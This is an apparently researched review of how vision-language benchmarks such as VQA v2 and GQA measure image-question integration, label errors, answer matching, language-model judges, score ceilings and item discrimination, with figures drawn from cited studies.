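At least for LXMERT, scoring well on VQA v2 and GQA required combining the image with the question. Without interactions between the two, it scored about as well as the original blind models, which got 44.3% on VQA v2 and 41.1% on GQA. At least 30 points of its VQA v2 score and 19 points of its GQA score therefore came from those interactions. By contrast, on six of seven tasks built from social media posts, such as predicting a tweet's sentiment from its text and picture, removing the interactions from the best model made almost no difference.

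However, not all the points a model keeps under EMAP come from guessing. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus, the question is "What color is the bus?", and a model scores the image and the question separately, then adds the scores.

| Possible answer | Score from the question | Score from the photograph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| red | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| blue | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| bus | −2 | 4 | 2 |

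The question alone would give "white", the photograph alone would give "bus", and adding their scores gives "red". This is integration by the usual definition, yet EMAP would leave the scores unchanged because the model only adds. Hessel and Lee point out that a model that only adds can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no rules that combine one fact from the text with one from the image. The exceptions are "exactly one of the two is true" and its opposite, which is the pattern in the bus and car example. They also generated more than five million random rules with three facts from each side, and an adding model could reproduce none of them exactly.

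EMAP also shows only that a model combines the image and the question, not that it reasons well. A model also combines them if it uses a shortcut, such as answering "tennis" whenever the question mentions a sport and the picture contains a racket.

The method is awkward to apply to current VLMs because most of them write their answers freely, whereas LXMERT chose from a fixed list of about 3,100 answers for VQA v2 and 1,800 for GQA. Researchers would have to define such a list and have the model score every answer on it for hundreds of thousands of combinations.

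### Giving the model the wrong photograph or the wrong question

A test that takes less work is to swap one input for another from elsewhere in the dataset. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) did this on 23 benchmarks, including GQA, in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*. They prefer swapping to removing the image because models rarely see blank pictures in training and may respond to them unpredictably.

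The test used the majority vote of three open Cambrian-1 models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The answer always had to match the stored answer for whichever input was correct. In the last column, neither input was correct.

| Benchmark | Both correct | Wrong photograph | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 65% | 32% | 7% | 6% |
| POPE (is a given object in the picture?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
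| MMBench | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% |

On GQA, having the right photograph raised accuracy by about 33 points. The photograph was almost useless without its question, so few of the correct answers can have come from the image alone. On MMBench, by contrast, the models got 72% with the wrong question, apparently because the answer options stayed the same and often only one of them fitted the picture. In a similar example using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model was asked about the temperature on a cold, rainy day, with the options "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none", and chose "sour" because of the picture.

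Madaan and colleagues class GQA as a dataset that models can partly answer from the question, because the 32% score with only the question right is 26 points above the score with both inputs wrong. That gap overstates how well models guess, because coin tosses on GQA's yes/no and choice questions alone would earn about 23 points. Such luck mostly disappears when both inputs are wrong, since a model may answer "yes" when the stored answer is "wood". If their GQA questions have the usual mix, luck could explain all but about nine of the 32 points.

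A model given the wrong photograph may answer correctly about what it sees and still be marked wrong. One of the 23 benchmarks, labelled COCO, provides an example. It uses COCO photographs to test object recognition, with questions about counting and relative position, so its results don't apply to COCO Captions. On its counting questions, the models scored 74% with the correct inputs, 22% with both inputs wrong, and only 4% with the right question and the wrong photograph. Guessing without the photograph would have scored higher than 4%. The models most likely counted the objects in the unrelated picture and often found none.

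Madaan and colleagues recommend using a model that was not trained on the benchmark, but they do not say whether theirs was trained on GQA, though it may have been. They also tested LLaVA-NeXT, an improved version of LLaVA-1.5. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) describes training on academic question-answering data as one of LLaVA-1.5's main changes. Such training would teach a model which answers are common, raising its score even when it is shown the wrong photograph.

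| Model | GQA, both correct | GQA, wrong photograph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-1 8B (2024) | 64% | 32% | 32 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (2024) | 64% | 33% | 31 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 60% | 27% | 33 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B (2025) | 61% | 28% | 33 points |

The newer Qwen models score a little lower with both the right and the wrong photograph, but the gap between the two conditions is almost the same for all four models. If training on GQA did raise some of the scores, it seems to have raised them about equally in both conditions.

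### Dividing the credit between words and pixels

Tests based on accuracy miss cases where a model uses the image but answers wrongly. If a model mistakes a red bus for orange, its answer is wrong with the correct photograph and probably also with a different one, so the photograph appears to have contributed nothing even though the answer came from it. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) therefore measures how much each input changes the model's output, whether or not the answer is right.

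Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a reward fairly among players who earned it together. When the method is applied to a vision-language model, the players are the pieces of the input and the reward is the probability of the model's answer. For example, the probability that a model answers "red" might be 10% when both inputs are hidden, 30% when it sees only the question, 20% when it sees only the photograph, and 90% when it sees both.

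- Adding the question raises the probability by 20 points if it comes first and by 70 if it comes after the photograph. The average is 45.
- Adding the photograph raises it by 10 points if it comes first and by 60 if it comes after the question. The average is 35.

The text's share of the credit is 45 / (45 + 35), or 56%. In practice, every word and every patch of the image is a separate player. Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of combinations, then add up their sizes separately for the text and the image, ignoring whether each piece raised or lowered the probability.

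| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Text's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | VQA v2 | 72.5% | 51.5% |
| LXMERT | GQA | 60.3% | 57.8% |
| ALBEF | VQA v2 | 76.0% | 66.7% |

ALBEF had the higher VQA v2 score and relied more on the text, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. The text's share varied from one example to the next, with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

A balanced share does not prove integration, though, because Shapley values split any joint effect evenly between the inputs. If a model gives an answer a probability of 10% with no input, 10% with either input alone, and 90% with both, the whole increase requires both inputs, and the text's share is 50%. If the probability with either input alone is instead 50% and the other values stay the same, each input adds 40 percentage points independently, and the text's share is again 50%.

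In the 2024 study, Parcalabescu and Frank extended the method to models that write their answers, by averaging the shares over all the words of the answer. They used 100 random questions per dataset. On VQA v2, the text's share was 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, and 89% and 97% for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. On the balanced GQA questions, the text's share was between 90% and 96% for the three models whose figures they give.

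A text share of 97% can come from a model that needs the photograph for every answer. Suppose a red bus fills the photograph, so any one of its 36 patches is enough to show the colour, and the only word that matters is "color". If these 37 pieces are revealed in random order, the word is the piece that makes the answer possible unless it comes first, which happens once in 37 times. The word therefore gets 36/37 of the credit, or 97%, and the patches share the remaining 3%. If the model needed every patch, each piece would get 1/37 and the text's share would be 3%. The measure depends heavily on whether the visual evidence is repeated across the picture, which has little to do with whether the model uses the image and question together.

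This may also help to explain why Parcalabescu and Frank found that the text's share fell by 1 to 30 points when the models explained their answers. They consider it inconsistent for a model to rely little on the image when answering but to rely on it more when explaining. However, an explanation usually mentions more details than a one-word answer, so more of the patches would matter.

Different methods can give different results for the same model. On VQA v2, LXMERT's accuracy was 31% without the image and 8% without the text. The Perceptual Score, the swapping method that Madaan and colleagues adapted, gave 41.6 for the text and 32.5 for the image, which suggests that LXMERT relied more on text. According to Shapley values, it relied on the two almost equally. Accuracy without the text is a poor guide to how much a model relies on each, because a model needs to know the question to answer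 it.

### Looking for signs inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of models answering questions with the image present. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it could not answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations.

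The examples were matched so that the probes could not rely on the topic. In each match, two rewordings of the same question about the same image had different labels. A standard probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, and 61% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, where guessing would give 50%. Probes based on the difference between matched examples reached 92% and 77%.

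Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes answer from the wording of the question and at other times form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They have not tested this by changing the activations to see whether the answers change. The labels are also indirect, because a model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image when it had one. The results come from radiology and exam questions, and it is unknown whether the same signs appear on VQA v2 or GQA.

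### Hiding part of the photograph

If a model needs the photograph, hiding most of it should lower the model's accuracy. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as whether there is a baseball glove in the picture. When they randomly removed 75% of the image tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about three points. The study did not use VQA v2, COCO Captions or GQA, although Liao and colleagues' results for shrunken photographs suggest that GQA scores can be similarly stable.

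Removing image tokens does not remove a proportional amount of information. Lan and colleagues point out that the visual encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture before the tokens reach the language model. They therefore also blacked out parts of the picture, which had a larger effect than removing tokens.

| POPE photograph | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
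| Complete | 94% | 96% |
| Half blacked out | 87% | 87% |
| Three quarters blacked out | 76% | 81% |
| No image | 50% | 50% |

Without an image, LLaVA and Qwen did no better than chance on POPE, so their scores did not come from language priors alone. Adding the complete image raised LLaVA's score by 44 points and Qwen's by 46. With only a quarter of the image visible, the gains were still 26 and 31 points.

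This could mean that the models integrate image and question weakly, so they form a rough impression of the scene and don't check it for the object in the question. Or a rough impression may be enough to answer most of the questions. A person who sees a quarter of a baseball field might also say that there is a glove somewhere, and would usually be right.

Experiments that edit the object in the image suggest, with some reservations, that models integrate image and question only weakly. For questions whose correct answer was "yes", Lan and colleagues blacked out the object, then blacked out a whole box around it, and finally used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated.

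| Photograph | LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "yes" | Qwen3-VL-32B answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97% | 96% |
| Object blacked out | 87% | 90% |
| Box around the object blacked out | 71% | 74% |
| Object replaced | 63% | 35% |

After the replacement, the correct answer should be "no", but six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Blacking out only the object is a weaker test because it leaves a silhouette, and a glove-shaped one on a player's hand is reasonable evidence of a glove. The replacement test is also imperfect, since "yes" would still be correct if the picture contained a second glove. Answers from people who saw the same edited pictures would show how many of the models' answers were reasonable.

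The hidden parts still had some effect on the models. Lan and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no", and the preference for "yes" shrank when they hid the object, even when the answer stayed the same. A score that counts only final answers does not reflect this change.

Replacing an image with a written description also tests whether a rough impression is enough. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight open models on nine benchmarks, again not including these three, using descriptions written by another model. In roughly a third of the model-benchmark pairs, the model did at least as well with the description as with the image. On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture, accuracy averaged 78.6% with the images and 9.5% without them. The descriptions worked nearly as well as the images, so the models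 needed visual information but could get enough of it from a summary. On CLEVR, which shows coloured blocks and balls, descriptions worked less well because they often missed details such as the shape of a partly hidden object.

### An experiment that could separate the two explanations

VQA v2's complementary pairs would make a good test, because the two photographs look alike but have different answers. Researchers could show people both photographs with most of the picture hidden, and use their answers to sort the pairs. If people still get both right, the general impression is enough. If they get both right only with the complete photographs, the answer depends on detail. Models would then answer the same questions about the same complete and partly hidden photographs. The two explanations predict different results:

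| Pairs and photographs | If a rough impression is enough | If integration is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Impression pairs, partly hidden | Model gets both right, as people do | Model often gives the same answer to both |
| Detail pairs, complete | Model gets both right | Model often gives the same answer to both |
| Detail pairs, partly hidden | Model fails, as people do | Model fails |

The middle row matters most. A model that does well there has used the question to find a detail in the photograph, and its accuracy stays stable on partly hidden pictures because the questions are easy. A model that does badly there might be failing to recognise what the photograph shows, rather than failing to combine it with the question. To check, researchers could add a sentence that describes the relevant part of each photograph, such as "the bus is blue and the car is red", without saying which part the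 question is about. If the model then answers correctly, it can combine the question with the facts, and its problem was recognising them.

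## How many of the counted errors are the tests' own?

A model may answer wrongly because it misread the photograph or failed to connect it with the question. It may also answer correctly and still get no credit. On VQA v2 and GQA, this happens for three reasons:

- The stored answer is wrong. *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021) gives the example of a GQA question, "Do the door and the logo have the same color?", whose stored answer is "yes" although the door is white and the logo is green.
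- Several answers are right. For one photograph, GQA asks "What is on the motorbike that the person is riding?" and accepts only "mirror", as *CHIRP* (2025) points out.
- The answer is right but the wording differs. One VQA v2 question asks which country's flag a picture shows. The annotators wrote "usa" and "united states of america", so a model that answered "american" scored zero, according to Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*.

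A more forgiving comparison of words would fix the flag question, but for the question about the door and the logo, someone has to look at the picture and correct the stored answer.

### Why annotators disagree on VQA v2

VQA v2 keeps all ten annotators' answers, so disagreement among them shows which questions are doubtful. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) calls a question's most common answer disputed if fewer than half of the annotators gave it. Of the 214,354 validation questions, 41,201 (19%) have a disputed answer.

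A disputed answer may still be correct, and it earns full marks if at least four of the ten annotators gave it.

Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019), in *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, asked workers to explain why answers to the same question differed. They used 15,034 VQA v2 training questions whose ten answers were not all identical, and 29,921 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Five workers marked every reason that applied to each question, and a reason counted if at least two of them chose it.

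Across both sets, 81% of the questions were ambiguous. In 73%, the answers differed in their level of detail, such as "plane" and "Boeing", and in 68% they included synonyms. These were also the three most common reasons for disagreement in VQA v2 alone. Careless answers explained the disagreement in only about 1% of the questions, so hiring better annotators would not have reduced it much.

For more than half of the questions, people's answers differed for three reasons at once, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from each. For example, people answered "Where are the baby elephants?" with "right", "on the grass" and "next to mom and dad". These answers differ in wording, but they also reflect slightly different readings of the question.

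### Audits of VQA v2

Guo also tested whether the questions that models get wrong are more doubtful than the rest. Six vision-language models answered 50,000 validation questions, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the most common human answer.

| Questions | Share with a disputed answer |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 19% |
| Failed by one model (median) | 44% |
| Failed by three models (median) | 59% |
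| Failed by all six | 66% |

The share rises because a good model usually gets a clear question right, but even a model that sees the picture perfectly will fail a question whose stored answer is bad. All six models failed 13.4% of the questions. About two thirds of those, or 9% of the whole sample, had a disputed answer. The other 4.6% of the sample had an answer that at least half of the annotators agreed on, so those questions are better for finding real mistakes by the models.

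Guo's rule was stricter than VQA accuracy, but the pattern remained when a model failed a question only if fewer than three annotators had given its answer. Under this looser rule, 77% of the questions that all six models failed were disputed.

The same thing happens with labels that people have checked against the picture. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object, 11% of the validation labels are wrong. Among the photographs that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group got wrong, 61% of the labels are wrong.

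*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, from DatologyAI, checked the 2,297 VQA v2 questions that all 27 of its models had failed. It gave them to GPT-5.2 along with the stored answers, and removed the 1,585 that GPT-5.2 flagged as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution. Those make up only 0.7% of VQA v2. Even with two noisier benchmarks included, the check removed less than 1% of the questions.

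But the check covered only 1% of VQA v2. When the stored answer to a yes/no question is wrong, the check leaves the question out if even one model gives the same wrong answer. If each of the 27 models had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be 0.95 to the power of 27, or 25%, so the check would miss three quarters of such errors. It is more informative that GPT-5.2 rejected 69% of the questions it did examine.

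Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took 600 yes/no questions from VQA v2 and inspected every one that at least one leading model had got wrong. They rejected 352 of the 600 (59%), including "Does the baby have socks on?", for a photograph in which it is impossible to tell.

Vendrow and colleagues wanted a set on which a reliable model could score 100%, so they removed any question open to doubt, including ones that most people would answer the same way. The 59% figure is therefore not the share of VQA v2 that is faulty.

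Vendrow and colleagues checked each of the 248 remaining questions by hand, so any mistake on them is the model's. Of the 12 models they tested, all from January 2025 or earlier, GPT-4o and o1 made the fewest mistakes, with 6 each (2%), and GPT-4o mini made the most, with 29 (12%). Small differences mean little, since o1 made 6 mistakes at one setting and 10 at another. But noisy labels don't explain all the errors that strong models make on VQA v2, even on easy questions.

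### What GQA inherits from its scene graphs

GQA's stored answers come from scene graphs, so an error in one graph can spoil several questions. If the annotators overlooked a cup, the program that writes the questions may ask "Is there a cup near the plate?" and store the answer "no". *CHIRP* lists a similar case among GQA's incorrect answers. Hudson and Manning's object detector did not catch every such omission.

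*'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* describes a hand check of 600 GQA questions that found six kinds of fault. Some questions have wrong labels, and some ask about objects missing from the picture, such as "Does the marker look narrow?", which has the stored answer "yes" although the picture contains no marker. Others contain references that fit more than one object, such as a question about the hair of "the person in front of the cabinets" when two people are standing there. The other three kinds involve singular and plural forms, synonyms or broader terms, and questions with several correct answers. About 2.9% of the training and validation questions are ambiguous.

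*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) offers a rough measure of the errors in GQA's scene graphs. A program changed one detail in GQA questions and worked out the new answers from the graphs. People then answered a mixture of old and new questions without knowing which was which, and scored about four points lower on the new ones. Mismatches between the picture and the graph, such as an object that appears in only one of them, accounted for 3.5 of those points. This counts only the extra errors in the new questions, but the original questions come from the same graphs, so they must have some of the same faults.

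The most recent audit is in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), which describes a project to train a vision-language model on its own mistakes. Before the training, people checked 100 of the model's apparent failures, some of them on questions from GQA. The model was wrong in 45 cases, the stored label was wrong in 37, and the question was ambiguous in 18. Wrong labels were most common in questions about attributes, such as an object's colour.

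So more than half of the failures were due to errors in the test. But the sample contained 20 failures for each of five types of question, some of which did not come from GQA, and Guo's results show that bad labels are concentrated among failures. The share of bad labels in GQA as a whole must be much lower.

### Right answers in the wrong words

Mañas and colleagues measured how often VQA accuracy gives low scores to answers that people accept. They collected about 22,000 answers that models of the time gave to questions from VQA v2 and two similar datasets, and had five people judge each one. In 3,601 cases (16%), at least four of the five accepted the answer but it scored less than half a point. In 379 cases (2%), people rejected the answer but it scored more than half a point.

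They then sorted 400 of the wrongly rejected answers by cause. Half of these came from VQA v2. Some answers belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | asked what the sticks are for, "balance" or "pushing" | 34% |
| Too much or too little detail | "on the right" instead of "right" | 28% |
| Synonym | "field" and "grassland" | 21% |
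| Vague question or evasive answer | asked how many sheep there are, "many" | 18% |
| The human judges were mistaken | – | 8% |
| Different form of the same word | "rectangular" and "rectangle" | 6% |
| Broader or narrower term | "vegetables" and "carrots" | 5% |

Synonyms, the problem people usually mention, explain only about a fifth of the cases. Many of the others are harder to fix with a list of equivalent words, because the answers differ in meaning, as "balance" and "pushing" do.

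Newer models still run into this problem. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on six other short-answer benchmarks. A model that correctly read "Air France" on a plane got no credit because the stored answer was "Airfrance". On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, 28% to 48% of each model's errors were acceptable answers, and counting them as correct would have raised the scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On a set of machine-written questions about charts, where most answers are numbers, 0% to 4% of errors were acceptable answers.

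If VQA v2 and GQA follow the same pattern, few correct answers to their yes/no and number questions are marked wrong, and most of the correct answers that are marked wrong are to open questions.

### Asking for a single word or phrase

Chat models tend to reply in full sentences. If a model says "The couch is white", VQA v2's scoring program removes "the", compares "couch is white" with the expected answer "white", and gives no credit. GQA requires an exact match, so the sentence fails there too. Researchers therefore often add an instruction such as "Answer the question using a single word or phrase."

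The instruction improves the score without improving the model's vision. Unlike fine-tuning, it does not teach the model which synonym the annotators prefer.

Published comparisons of the same model on VQA v2 or GQA with and without this instruction are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who reworded the prompt in seven harmless ways, such as changing "Give a short exact answer only" to "Provide a brief, exact answer". Between 6% and 23% of individual results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The models always output the most likely next word, so random variation in the replies did not cause the changes.

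The overall score changes by less than those percentages, because many of the changes cancel out. If 6% of the results change from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, 10% have changed but the score rises by only two points. Every rewording counted in the 6% to 23% still asked for a short answer. Ye and colleagues also tried the question with no instruction, but excluded it because they regarded it as a deliberately hostile test. Dropping the instruction would probably have a bigger effect than rewording it.

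Another solution is to accept any reply that contains the stored answer, as *Latent-Lens* does for GQA. This handles full sentences but also accepts some wrong replies, such as "not white" when the stored answer is "white". Ye and colleagues used a more cautious version that counts only stored answers of more than three letters, which excludes answers such as "yes", "no" and "red".

### Language models as judges

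Mañas and colleagues proposed a more flexible method called LAVE, in which a language model grades the answer. It works as follows:

1. Drop any human answer that is less than a quarter as common as the most popular one.
2. Give the language model the question, the remaining human answers, the answer to be graded, and eight worked examples of grading.
3. Ask it to explain its reasoning and then rate the answer from 1 to 3.
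4. Convert the rating r to a score of (r − 1) / 2, so that 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1.

They measured how closely LAVE followed human ratings, using a rank correlation in which 100 is perfect agreement. These are the results with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Model that answered | Questions | VQA accuracy | LAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | VQA v2 | 71.5 | 74.3 |
| PromptCap | VQA v2 | 65.8 | 72.0 |
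| BLIP, fine-tuned on Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 84.9 | 83.6 |
| BLIP-2 | Visual Genome | 41.2 | 60.2 |
| All nine combinations | three datasets | 60.1 | 68.9 |

On VQA v2, the judge was only slightly better than the simple formula, and for one model it was slightly worse. It helped much more on Visual Genome's questions, which have one stored answer each instead of ten. GQA also has one stored answer per question, so a judge would probably change its scores more than VQA v2's.

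The judge, GPT-3.5, sometimes accepted uninformative answers. It marked "sink" correct for "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" correct for "What does this device generally do?" Mistakes like these matter most for weak models, which give more wrong answers that the judge could accept. The human ratings were not very consistent either, with an agreement score of 62 out of 100, so even a perfect judge could not have matched them all.

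Newer judges are better. Ye and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat to review the answers the official scoring had rejected, and compared its decisions with people's on 570 of them. When it accepted an answer, people agreed 97.6% of the time, and it found 95.5% of the answers that people accepted. A second language model agreed with it on 89.5% of the full set.

These judges reviewed only rejected answers, so they could raise a score but never lower it. They also were not given the picture. If GQA wrongly lists the door and the logo as the same colour, a judge that reads only text will mark the correct answer "no" as wrong.

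Judges that do see the picture can reject the stored answer, but they are less reliable. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, a committee of three models reviewed the 100 failures that people had checked. It kept only one of the 37 failures with wrong labels, but it also threw out 15 of the 45 real mistakes, 12 of them because it disagreed with a correct label. Correcting the score with this committee's verdicts would make the model look better than it is.

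Guo found similar problems when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged image labels. Together, the two models caught 68% of the wrong labels on hard ImageNet photographs and 47% on random ones. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusual photographs, they caught one of the 14 wrong labels that a person had identified.

### How high could a perfect model score?

A model that saw everything correctly would still not score 100% on either test. These are estimates of what it could reach.

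| Test | Model | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | fine-tuned | about 90%, give or take five points |
| VQA v2 | zero-shot | 80% to 85% |
| GQA | fine-tuned | about 90% |
| GQA | zero-shot | below 89%, by an unknown amount |

Disputed questions limit the maximum score on VQA v2. A model that always gave the most common human answer would get full marks on the 81% of questions that are not disputed, but often only partial credit on the rest. Its score would be 98% if three annotators typically gave the most common answer to a disputed question, and 92% if two did.

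A model cannot reach that limit through good vision alone, because it would also have to predict which of several good answers the annotators preferred. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned PaliGemma model scored 86.29%, possibly with the help of leaked answers. The estimate of 90%, which lies between that score and the limit, is a judgement rather than a measurement.

The zero-shot estimate for VQA v2 starts from the human score of 80.83%, which a model could slightly exceed by always choosing the most common wording.

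The GQA estimate is based on the human score of 89.3%. It is more reliable than the VQA v2 estimates because it comes from a direct measurement, but the people tested used an interface that suggested accepted answers, which a zero-shot model doesn't have. A fine-tuned model could score slightly higher than people if it learned the graph annotators' habits.

The human score also limits how much of a model's loss on GQA can be due to bad labels. People lost 10.7 points, including those lost through their own mistakes. A model that scores 65% loses 35. If faulty questions lower the model's score no more than they lowered people's, at least 24 of those 35 points have another cause, either a real mistake or a correct answer whose wording the interface would have corrected.

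## Why do strong models score alike on these tests?

Because some answers are disputed, even a model that read every photograph perfectly would score only about 90% on VQA v2. Fine-tuned models have been within ten points of that limit since 2021. The table compares older specialist systems with newer vision-language models. MCB's score comes from Goyal and colleagues, MAC's from Hudson and Manning, and LXMERT's from Parcalabescu and Frank. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives the figures for PaliGemma 2 and Gemma 3, and *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) gives those for LLaVA-1.5. Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL, and Guo, Huang and colleagues tested the last two models in the table in *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026).

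| Model | Year | VQA v2 | GQA | Training on the test's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCB | 2017 | 62.3% | – | fine-tuned |
| MAC | 2019 | – | 54.1% | fine-tuned |
| LXMERT | 2019 | 72.5% | 60.3% | fine-tuned |
| Yan and colleagues' system | 2021 | 81.3% | – | fine-tuned |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2023 | 78.5% | 61.9% | both tests in its training mixture |
| PaliGemma 2, largest version | 2024 | 85.8% | – | fine-tuned |
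| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2024 | – | 62.3% | tested as released |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 2025 | 85.1% | – | fine-tuned |
| The same model | 2025 | 72.9% | – | pre-trained only |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2025 | – | 67.2% | tested as released |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | – | 67.4% | tested as released |

A model tested as released is zero-shot only if its makers left the benchmark out of its training, which outsiders usually can't check.

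The best VQA v2 score in the table rose by 19 points between 2017 and 2021, and by less than five after that. On GQA, LXMERT, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL are within two points of one another, although LXMERT is five years older than Qwen2-VL. The two newest GQA scores are higher partly because of how the answers were judged. Guo and colleagues chose 3,500 questions, five for each of 700 photographs, and used a language model to help judge the answers, so a good synonym could earn credit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.9% under that procedure and 61% in Madaan and colleagues' experiments.

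Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić (2025), in *DARE*, call the standard benchmarks "largely saturated". That description fits fine-tuned models on VQA v2, but the largest Gemma 3 model scored 12 points lower before fine-tuning.

### Questions that cannot separate models

The top four entries in the 2016 competition were 0.15 points apart on yes/no questions and 1.51 points apart on questions with a number as the answer, but 7.03 points apart on the rest. Goyal and colleagues attributed both narrow gaps to language priors. This explanation is less convincing for the number questions. Even the winner scored only about 35% on them, so the entries may all have counted badly.

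A question separates models only if some get it right and others get it wrong, and it ranks them properly only if the better models are the ones that get it right. Item discrimination measures this. It is the correlation, across models, between success on one question and overall score:

discrimination = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average overall score of the models that got the question right, and M₀ is the average for those that got it wrong. The standard deviation of the overall scores is s, and p is the share of models that got the question right.

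Suppose five models answer three questions. The questions are real but the results are invented.

| Model | Overall score | What color is the toilet? | What is the woman to the right of the boat holding? | Do the door and the logo have the same color? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | right | wrong | right |
| B | 50% | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | 60% | right | right | right |
| D | 70% | right | right | wrong |
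| E | 80% | right | right | wrong |
| Discrimination | | none | 0.87 | −0.58 |

The standard deviation of the overall scores is 14.1 points. For the question about the woman, M₁ is 70, M₀ is 45 and p is 0.6, so the discrimination is 25 / 14.1 × 0.49, or 0.87. The question about the door has a wrong stored answer, so the models that see well lose the mark. M₁ is 50 and M₀ is 66.7, which gives a discrimination of −0.58. Every model correctly answers the question about the colour of the toilet, so there is no M₀ and the discrimination is undefined. That question only adds one mark to each score.

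Five models are too few to measure a question's discrimination reliably. If model B had guessed correctly about the woman, the discrimination of that question would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.71.

Easy and faulty questions narrow the gap between models' scores. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, every model gets 50 questions right, 10 have faulty stored answers that no model gives, and the other 40 separate good models from bad ones. A model that gets 40% of those 40 questions right scores 66 on the test, and one that gets 80% of them right scores 82, so a 40-point gap on the useful questions becomes a 16-point gap overall.

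### Choosing the questions that discriminate

In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, the DatologyAI team used its 27 models to calculate item discrimination for the questions in its 33 datasets. For each skill, such as reading charts or counting, the team removed the questions that its blind models had solved and those that GPT-5.2 had flagged as faulty. It then ranked the rest by discrimination and kept the top ones in a smaller test called DatBench. Questions that all 27 models failed have almost no discrimination, so the ranking would have dropped them. The team reserved up to 20% of the places for those that GPT-5.2 had judged sound, so that the test would still challenge stronger models.

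VQA v2 supplies 97% of the questions in the "general" pool. The models scored between 65% and 80% on the original pool and between 10% and 65% on DatBench's selection from it, so the range widened from 15 points to 55.

Most of that stretching must come from selecting questions by discrimination. Removing the guessable and faulty questions widened the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and the much smaller InternVL2-2B only from 15.4 points to 18.1.

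Some of the spread also comes from the selection, because questions chosen for separating 27 particular models will separate those models. A fairer test would measure the spread among models that weren't used to choose the questions. All 27 models have between one and ten billion parameters, and the team expects different questions to be most useful for larger models. A question that separates a 2-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one may be trivial for Gemma-4-31B.

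The selection exposes questions that make the test worse at telling models apart. In the team's results for documents, total discrimination peaked when the test included about three quarters of the questions. Adding the rest lowered it, because weaker models did better than stronger ones on some of those questions.

### Training on the test's own questions

Fine-tuning nearly erases the differences between models on VQA v2. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists scores for three sizes of Gemma 3 before and after fine-tuning, and for three fine-tuned sizes of PaliGemma 2.

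| Version | Gemma 3, pre-trained only | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | PaliGemma 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 63.9% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| Middle | 71.2% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Largest | 72.9% | 85.1% | 85.8% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models from nine points to one. The smallest model gained 20 points and the largest gained 12, and all six fine-tuned models scored within two points of one another.

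Strong models score alike partly because the larger ones had less room to improve. Fine-tuning also teaches models the annotators' habits, which a small model can pick up about as well as a large one. Scores converge when matching those habits adds many points and being better at recognizing what is in the image adds few.

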